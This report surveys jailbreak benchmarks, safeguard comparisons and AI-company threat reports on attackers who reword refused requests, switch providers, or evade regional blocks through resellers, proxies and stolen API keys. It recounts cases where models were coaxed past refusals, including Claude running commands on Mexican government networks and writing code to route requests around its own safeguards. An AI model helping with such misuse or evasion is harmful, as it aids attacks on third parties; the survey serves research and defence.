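Some requests were also hard to classify. FAR.AI's outside experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, because many of the materials and procedures also have industrial or educational uses. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) calls chemistry one of the clearest testbeds for this problem. Scale AI developed the DualChem benchmark, under an agreement with a centre at the US standards agency NIST, to test whether models help with chemistry that could be used for either research or harm.

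A larger limit is that FAR.AI used only attacks prepared in advance. It left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, judged Claude much less favourably, concluding that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

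Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Franco posted the paper on 16 June 2026, a week after Fable 5's release. By then the US government had restricted the model over a jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after that jailbreak was dealt with, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. A clean result in mid-July doesn't rule out a serious weakness in mid-June, or other weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

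The UK's AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards in time instead of dollars. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute broke every system it tested, but that the time required varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, which fits FAR.AI's finding that biology is the best-protected domain. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), and credited the improvement to engineering effort.

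### Scoring harmless requests as well

A model that refused everything would do perfectly in FAR.AI's test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tried to correct for this in the Safety Index that it launched on 1 December 2026. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If refusals made up two thirds of a simple average, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92. (The two-thirds weight is only an illustration.)

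The index draws on five evaluations. Artificial Analysis developed one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to see whether refusals hold under common jailbreaks. The other four are versions of the public tests OR-Bench, Iris Safety, CyberSecEval and FORTRESS. Scale Labs says the original FORTRESS pairs every adversarial request with a harmless counterpart, so that a model can't do well by refusing anything that mentions a dangerous subject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a set of requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, mixed with some toxic ones.

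Artificial Analysis limited the first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation and political preference. The index is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model would help with covert influence, where each message may look like ordinary opinion.

For the index, Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. It tests a proprietary model at the developer's own endpoint, with any filters the developer runs there. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without outside filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is the right comparison for judging what an attacker can reach, but it is less useful to a business choosing between hosted services, since an open-weight model behind a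 careful host's filters may be much better protected than its score indicates.

Tests of a single proprietary model show how much difference outer filters can make. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of it with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without biological classifiers rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI responded with an updated variant that refused every request on that benchmark. Testing only the production versions would not have shown anyone outside OpenAI that the filters accounted for nearly all the refusals.

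Open-weight models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests, even when all of them run without outside filters. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 15 such models by Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Arena tested them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It took 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times in a sealed environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also Chinese.

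Repeating a request made it more likely to succeed. Across the 15 models, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries, and for MiniMax the figure was 68.3%. If each try had been independent, MiniMax would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The lower figure suggests that MiniMax reliably refused some requests, so an attacker gains less from repetition than the single-try rate implies. Arena's agents also sometimes acted before they refused. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words.

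### Differences within one company's models

Protection varies among one company's own models, so the company's name is at best a rough guide to how well a model is protected. Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 models from five companies in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking and security firm Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attempts in all through longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got what the attacker wanted. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

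| Model | Success of single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast were almost equally easy to misuse with a single prompt. In multi-turn conversations, however, Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok the least.

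The safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in conversations about twice as often as those of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano (12% and 13%). Failure rates for Amazon's three models ranged from 8% to 31%. Rates for Anthropic's five models varied the least, from 11% to 16%.

The reasoning setting had the clearest effect. When Conley and Chang turned it on for Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88% to 43%. Timm and colleagues also expect more reasoning to make models harder to jailbreak, since it gives them more opportunity to detect an attack, so they ran their tests at high settings. Their results for Grok and Gemini may therefore overstate the safety of the versions many people use. A developer who turns reasoning off to get faster or cheaper answers may weaken the safeguards without realising it, and an attacker who can choose the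 setting will choose the one with weaker safeguards.

Cisco's percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's. Cisco's prompts covered hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as well as more serious harms, and it chose many of them because they had worked before. It also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. The conversation scores give the success rate per attempt, and each conversation included about five attempts, so the chance that at least one attempt in a conversation succeeds may be higher than the table shows.

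Cisco sells products for securing AI systems, so it benefits from the conclusion that no model is safe enough by itself. Readers therefore have more reason to doubt Cisco's general warning than its ranking of the models, which it has less obvious motive to distort.

### The same model behind different filters

The filters around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, isolated the filters' effect by comparing three cloud platforms in early 2025 with the same underlying model on each. It turned every safety filter to its strictest setting, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had already worked elsewhere.

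| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked on input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked on input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 |

Platform 1 blocked few harmless prompts but let nearly half the jailbreak prompts through to the model. Platform 3 stopped almost all of them, but also blocked 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review ordinary code. Platform 2 caught only two fewer jailbreak prompts than Platform 3 while blocking 125 fewer harmless ones. A well-designed filter can therefore improve protection while avoiding most over-refusal.

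Filters that checked the model's answers stopped two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. Unit 42 attributes these low numbers partly to the model, which often refused and so left the filter nothing to block. The figures in the table therefore measure how many attacks reached the model, and fewer would have succeeded.

Unit 42 did not name the platforms, so customers can't use the results to choose one. The filters have also had more than a year to change. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, and the article promotes them. The comparison is still useful because Unit 42 used the same model on every platform, so the differences must come from the platforms. An attacker who can't misuse a model through one cloud service might therefore succeed with the same model on another.

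### Where the rankings agree

Claude did well and Grok did badly in most comparisons from the first eight months of 2026. Cisco tested older versions than FAR.AI, with different prompts, and found that Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro were the easiest to misuse in conversations. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), an August bulletin from the security vendor F5, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. Because testers using different methods agree, FAR.AI's result is unlikely to be an accident of its toolkit.

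The order did not last, and by December 2026 all four companies had released newer models. An undated later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a security score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61. An attacker who used the July results to pick the easiest target might have found that target much harder to attack by winter.

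*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards gave way in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The safeguards on Google's model thus failed two to four times as often as those on OpenAI's models. FAR.AI's dollar estimates also favour OpenAI, but by a factor of dozens.

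The two gaps are compatible because a break rate counts any single success, while FAR.AI's cost is for a method that works on three quarters of requests. Small break rates also add up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an attacker about a 51% chance of at least one success in chemistry with GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 95% with Gemini 4 Neon. The real chances are probably lower because the same requests tend to fail repeatedly, as they did in Arena's test. Someone who needs one answer can still get it from a model that resists almost every attempt, but someone who needs help throughout a long project needs something closer to a universal jailbreak.

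Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack anonymous models. In a November 2026 contest with 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. This nearly fortyfold difference, found by skilled people choosing their own methods, supports FAR.AI's broader claim that safeguards are very uneven.

A single system's results can also differ this much between plain requests and attacks. The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 unnamed systems with and without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, 35 did worse than on plain requests and the other four did the same. Rankings based on plain requests therefore miss much of what matters for deliberate misuse. In FAR.AI's baseline test, for example, three of the four models answered at most one plain request in 360, so the test barely distinguished those three.

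One model's results can change even without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. SecureBio had also found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Small gaps between models in a ranking may therefore mean very little.

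### What a refusal test can't measure

All these tests measure only how a system responds to a request, so they leave out whether the provider detects misuse afterwards. A provider that answers a harmful request and bans the customer an hour later gets the same score as one that never checks its logs. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a criminal who tried that from a single account might be banned long before finding a universal jailbreak. Counting detection could change the rankings, but outsiders can't tell how.

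A compliant answer may also be wrong. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific, relevant and complete enough to be useful, but not whether the instructions would work. Earlier research found that jailbreaking a model lowers the quality of its answers, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues advise against relying on this loss of quality, citing newer work in which it disappears as models become more capable. Even an accurate answer may add little to what a basic internet search provides, as in the fraud study described earlier.

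Testers also behave differently from criminals. They try every model on the same list of requests, while a criminal may stop at the first model that helps. Arena's 735 requests came from real users, which makes its test closer to actual misuse than most. But Arena replayed them offline, so no user could rephrase a refused request or take it to another provider.

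## What is recorded of attackers using several models

Safeguard tests show that some models are easier to misuse than others, but not whether attackers exploit the difference. The best evidence of whether they do comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe abusive customers they have found and banned. Many of the attackers in these reports used more than one model, usually because they gave different models different jobs. Many others responded to a refusal by changing the request until the same model helped. Only a few people are known to have switched models because a safeguard hindered them, and none of them was running a cyberattack, a scam or an influence campaign.

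### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the case that looks most like provider shopping. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

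The user asked ChatGPT for advice on a plan that already had six parts. They wanted to spread negative comments about Takaichi, criticise her position on immigration (partly through emails to politicians from invented foreign residents), stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct anger at American tariffs, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing for a while.

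At the end of October the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, covering all of the six parts except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI's investigators searched for one of the hashtags and found a few uses of it on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The hashtag appeared beside memes about tariffs and Takaichi's supposed far-right connections.

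Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The campaign's reach may have been somewhat larger, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The campaign continued after the refusal, and OpenAI concluded that it appeared to have done so without ChatGPT. This does not show that another AI model planned it. The operators may have carried out their own plan, since the status report broadly followed an outline the user had brought to the first conversation. They seem to have had enough people to do so, as another of the user's documents claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence campaigns. The best sign of another AI tool is that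 one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its own models made them.

The user also said that the operators widely used open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and even if true, it doesn't connect either model with the plan against Takaichi.

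OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user returned to ChatGPT for help with the status report. If the user had written it elsewhere, OpenAI would have seen only the refusal.

### Leaving because of a safeguard

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, Anthropic's safeguards led people to send requests to another company's model.

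One case involved Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu was covertly distilling American models without permission. Distillation, a common technique, means training one model on another's answers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to capture the cybersecurity skills of the leading American models. It tried Claude Fable first and gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American developer's top model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other developer's model evidently answered, because Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses.

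This is the clearest published case of someone comparing safeguards and choosing the weaker ones. But Zhipu is hardly a typical attacker. It builds models itself, had many fake accounts and wanted training data, so it had the skill and the reason to compare several models carefully. A fraudster who needs a convincing email has less skill and less reason to do so.

The other case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily or evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

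Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then extended the fallback and, before release, tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test failed if any of those prompts still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the work as a way to reduce over-refusal.

On such a platform, software switches between providers, and the scientist who typed the question may never know that Claude would have refused it. Anthropic does not report what the more permissive models answered, so the case does not show what anyone gained from the switch. Anthropic also does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help to develop vaccines.

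A third person moved to weaker models within Anthropic's own range. This researcher was studying how a highly dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. They exchanged thousands of messages with these models over several weeks, mostly about study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the safeguards reduced the help the researcher received, even though they didn't stop the work.

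### Different models for different jobs

By late 2025, OpenAI was seeing more attackers who used several models. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives two examples of people who prepared work in ChatGPT that they apparently meant to continue elsewhere. In one, the users of a group of Chinese-language accounts wanted help with malware and phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). They also asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used.

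The second example was "Stop News", a Russian influence operation. Its operators asked ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos, split some scripts into pairs of sentences, and had ChatGPT turn each pair into an instruction for a video model. Videos from the operation later appeared on YouTube and TikTok, some with an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI could not identify the service that made them. It doesn't mention any refusal to make the videos, so the operators may just have preferred another tool.

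Anthropic's September report contains more such cases, and in some the reason for using a second model is clearer.

| Operation | Work done with Claude | Work done with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, run from China | About 2.36 million messages from invented daters in two weeks | Reply suggestions for paid human workers, scoring of faces, checks on photos and voices, profile pictures |
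| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts | Probably the images |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Design and programming | Running the finished system on the customer's premises |
| Chinese software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | About 16 software modules | A privately hosted model, connected to the finished software |
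| French-speaking activist hacking political organisations | Managing parts of the attacks and checking findings | Some of the findings that Claude checked |

The Bangladeshi operator had to use something else for pictures because Claude could not generate them. The dating apps' operators don't seem to have been escaping refusals either. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled, even in some where it recognised the harm in its reasoning. The operators used a smaller model for short suggestions and an image model for images, as a legitimate business might also do.

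Anthropic's ban cut off its models to a consultant who was building a surveillance system in Mali, but the system kept working because it ran on local models.

The company that provided the dating apps' image model would have seen only harmless-looking requests for portraits. It could have learned their purpose only from someone who saw the rest of the operation, so Anthropic's sharing of details with the other providers may have been more useful than a stricter filter at any of them.

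Two cases from February 2026 involved attacks on computer networks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control the traffic entering and leaving a network) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attackers relied on weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet. They also left attack plans, program code and data about the victims on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators found them.

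The files showed that the attackers used at least two commercial AI providers, which AWS does not name. One model wrote most of the tools and plans. They turned to the second when they needed help moving further into a particular victim's network. Once, they gave it the full layout of that network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan. AWS doesn't say that the first model had refused to help, and its account suggests the attackers were more likely seeking a second opinion. They did look for weaker defences among their victims, moving on to an easier network when one proved hard to break into.

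The other case is the theft of data from the Mexican government, which the Israeli security startup Gambit Security made public. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker took 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they had banned accounts involved, so the use of both companies' services is well established. The extent of the theft is less certain, because Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes one person.

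When Claude warned that the requests looked malicious, the hacker kept using it and changed approach until it complied. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused occasionally. Gambit says the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The hacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks, which credentials would open which systems, and how likely the victims were to notice.

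Some of Claude's "problems" may have been refusals, but Claims Journal doesn't say so. Gambit says ChatGPT then provided additional insights, while OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts to break its rules. Both could be right if ChatGPT rejected the openly malicious requests but answered others that looked like ordinary questions about networks. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day.

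### After a ban

Moves after a ban are hard to document because the provider usually can't see what the banned person does next. Two cases connect the same actor to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI presented this as a striking example of how attackers can move between models. It didn't say when the actor started using Claude, so the ban may have prompted the move, or the actor may have been using both companies' models all along.

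The second actor was in Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity by a returning offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. This person had apparently both returned to ChatGPT and used Claude, again in an unknown order. The case is also an example of one provider acting on another's warning, although Anthropic reviewed the activity itself before removing the account.

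Returning to the same provider is better documented. The "Stop News" operation returned to OpenAI's models after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. The chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator, who had already rotated through 29 accounts, to try again. OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to restart with a few changes after a disruption.

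Other attackers may continue without a replacement model after a ban. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a China-linked network whose posts attacked the Philippine president, a Philippine news site found part of the network still posting on X. OpenAI doesn't say whether the network's operators had found another model or were writing the posts themselves.

### Staying with the model that refused

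OpenAI's October 2025 report describes Russian-speaking malware developers who wanted programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. When ChatGPT refused their direct requests, they kept using it but asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI believes they assembled these into malware elsewhere. They used a small number of accounts and worked on the same code over successive conversations. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

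Anthropic saw the same behaviour in three very different operations. An Iranian developer was building software to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist turned to claims from anonymous sources. A Turkish company had a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. When Claude recognised one document as political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on.

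The most serious of these cases came from China's security services. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for suppressing unrest, but on another attempt it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

Staying with one model can take less work than switching. Rewording a request takes minutes, while an attacker who has built software around one model would have to adapt it to another. The Malaysian platform's operators had used Claude to build their control panels, and a Chinese police unit had used it to automate its daily reports. Both had more to rebuild than someone who only types questions into a chat window.

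OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of accounts, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, that asked ChatGPT for insults directed at Li Ying, a well-known dissident. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, and OpenAI does not mention any attempt to get them from another model. The same accounts used ChatGPT to write comments blaming American data centres for higher electricity prices.

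Those operators chose ChatGPT even though they had to hide their location to use it and could have used Chinese models without doing so. OpenAI said it could not tell why they had chosen an American model. They may have wanted better English or been used to ChatGPT.

### What the threat reports leave out

There is no proof in any of these cases that one provider refused to help with a cyberattack, a scam or an influence campaign and another provider's model then gave the same help. Zhipu comes closest, because Fable's safeguards blocked its work and another company's model answered, but Zhipu was copying a model's skills rather than doing any of these things. FAR.AI described moving between models only as something attackers could do.

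That is weak evidence that such switching is rare. A provider can see what attackers try next only if they stay on its service, so threat reports will overrepresent those who stay. Investigators learned more about the FortiGate and Mexican cases because they found material the attackers had left exposed, including records of their AI use.

Relying on one provider's records can also distort larger studies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Guru and colleagues infer from this and similar figures that attackers use AI less in the later stages of an attack. But the FortiGate attackers took this kind of problem to a second model, as did the hacker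 in Mexico, by Gambit's account. Attackers may have used other companies' models for some of the work that seems to be missing from Anthropic's records.

The recorded cases also can't be used to estimate what share of attackers switch models, because of how they were selected. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. An ordinary criminal who tries two chatbots and settles for the second is unlikely to appear in such a report.

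Companies also have to infer why people acted as they did, and they have reputations to protect. The Zhipu case makes Fable's safeguards look stronger than those of an unnamed competitor. Anthropic has not published its evidence for what Zhipu's employees thought. It also reports that, apart from distillation, none of its misuse cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain that, but so may the short time Fable 5 was available. It came out near the end of the period, and the US restrictions interrupted access to it.

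Users can even be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, believed it was using Kimi to analyse surveillance footage and see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

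## How attackers get past regional blocks and account bans

Moonshot is based in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It forwarded its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic found that the Chinese dating-app studio and the chikungunya platform had also used resellers to get access. Regional restrictions and account bans work only if a provider can tell who its users are, and these intermediaries make that difficult.

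### Who the rules exclude

Each large American provider publishes a list of the countries it serves. The table compares the lists for OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces, as of mid-2026, with Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as of April.

| Place | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea | No | No | No |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
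| Venezuela | No | Yes | No |
| Ethiopia, Sudan, Yemen, Mali, Central African Republic | Yes | Yes | No |

Sanctions law explains part of the table. It bars American companies from most business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so the three companies have little choice there. But no general embargo covers China, and all three companies are subject to the same American law, so their disagreements over Venezuela or Ethiopia probably reflect their own judgements of risk and cost.

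Anthropic doesn't serve Ethiopia, but people there can use OpenAI's or Google's models without breaking either company's regional rules. The rules can also differ between one company's endpoints, since Google suggests that people outside its supported regions try the same models through its cloud service. A shorter list of supported countries doesn't keep out everyone it excludes. The Russian-speaking propagandist who asked Claude to name people as militants was working from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, which is not on Anthropic's list.

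In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its regional ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company is therefore ineligible, even though Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that the firms could use Claude to train rival models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect.

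The American government briefly imposed a third test, nationality. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, and other developers now have to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality. An internet address or a bank card can't establish it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law, which had previously governed transfers of sensitive technology, not the use of a model.

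### How excluded users get in

The simplest method is to hide your location by routing traffic through another country. OpenAI found that two groups of accounts, both probably run from China, had done this. One wrote the comments about data centres and electricity prices. The other produced cartoons attacking American tariffs, and its requests contained terms typical of people who work with China's police. The bird flu researcher who used Anthropic's weaker models also connected through servers in the United States.

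*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. If the reports are correct, the companies used endpoints where another business dealt with the customer instead of Anthropic.

Individuals can buy access from a reseller without opening an account with the provider. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that this trade had expanded rapidly by October. Anthropic describes networks that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards, then pass customers' requests through them. Pooling the accounts lets the reseller keep operating after bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved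 its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were sharing suppliers.

A criminal who buys access from a reseller may escape the provider's monitoring, but gives the reseller a full record of the work. Some resellers save customers' conversations and sell them, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such records to train its models. Another reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model, and its software stole customers' Anthropic login details.

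### Google's findings on two China-linked groups

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how attackers try to open premium AI accounts in bulk. A group that Google tracks as UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that opens such accounts and immediately cancels them. The program's makers advertise that it handles the whole process, including the checks meant to stop automated sign-ups. Each account lasts only a short time, so a ban does the group little harm, and trial offers can cover part of the bill.

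The second group, UNC5673, has targeted governments, mainly in South and Southeast Asia. It used software that pooled several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which let its members split the cost and use all three companies' models from one place.

Google describes only an attempt by the first group, and does not report how many accounts either group obtained or what the second group asked the models to do. The findings therefore show that state-linked hackers want anonymous access to several providers, but not that they switched providers because one refused them.

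### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. Customers often expose keys by accident in published code or phone apps, and criminals search systematically for these keys.

Anthropic's September report describes several such thefts. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The French-speaking activist who attacked political organisations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

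A Russian-speaking criminal tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, which worked with several providers, and then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed. Anthropic says that in every case the keys came from customers' systems and not its own.

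According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and make the activity look like the victim's. The last use is the most serious problem for detection. A new account that asks for help breaking into a network looks suspicious, but the same request may attract less attention if it comes from an established software company, particularly one that tests its own security.

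### What the provider can no longer see

Resale weakens account-level detection because it mixes different people's requests in one account and spreads one person's requests over many. In an invented example, a reseller has 20 customers, one of them an attacker, who each send 500 requests. The reseller spreads each customer's requests evenly over 50 accounts, so each account carries 200 requests, ten of them from the attacker. An investigator who reads everything in one account sees 2% of the attacker's requests, and 95% of what they read comes from other customers. If the attacker has split the task into harmless-looking parts, those ten requests may reveal nothing.

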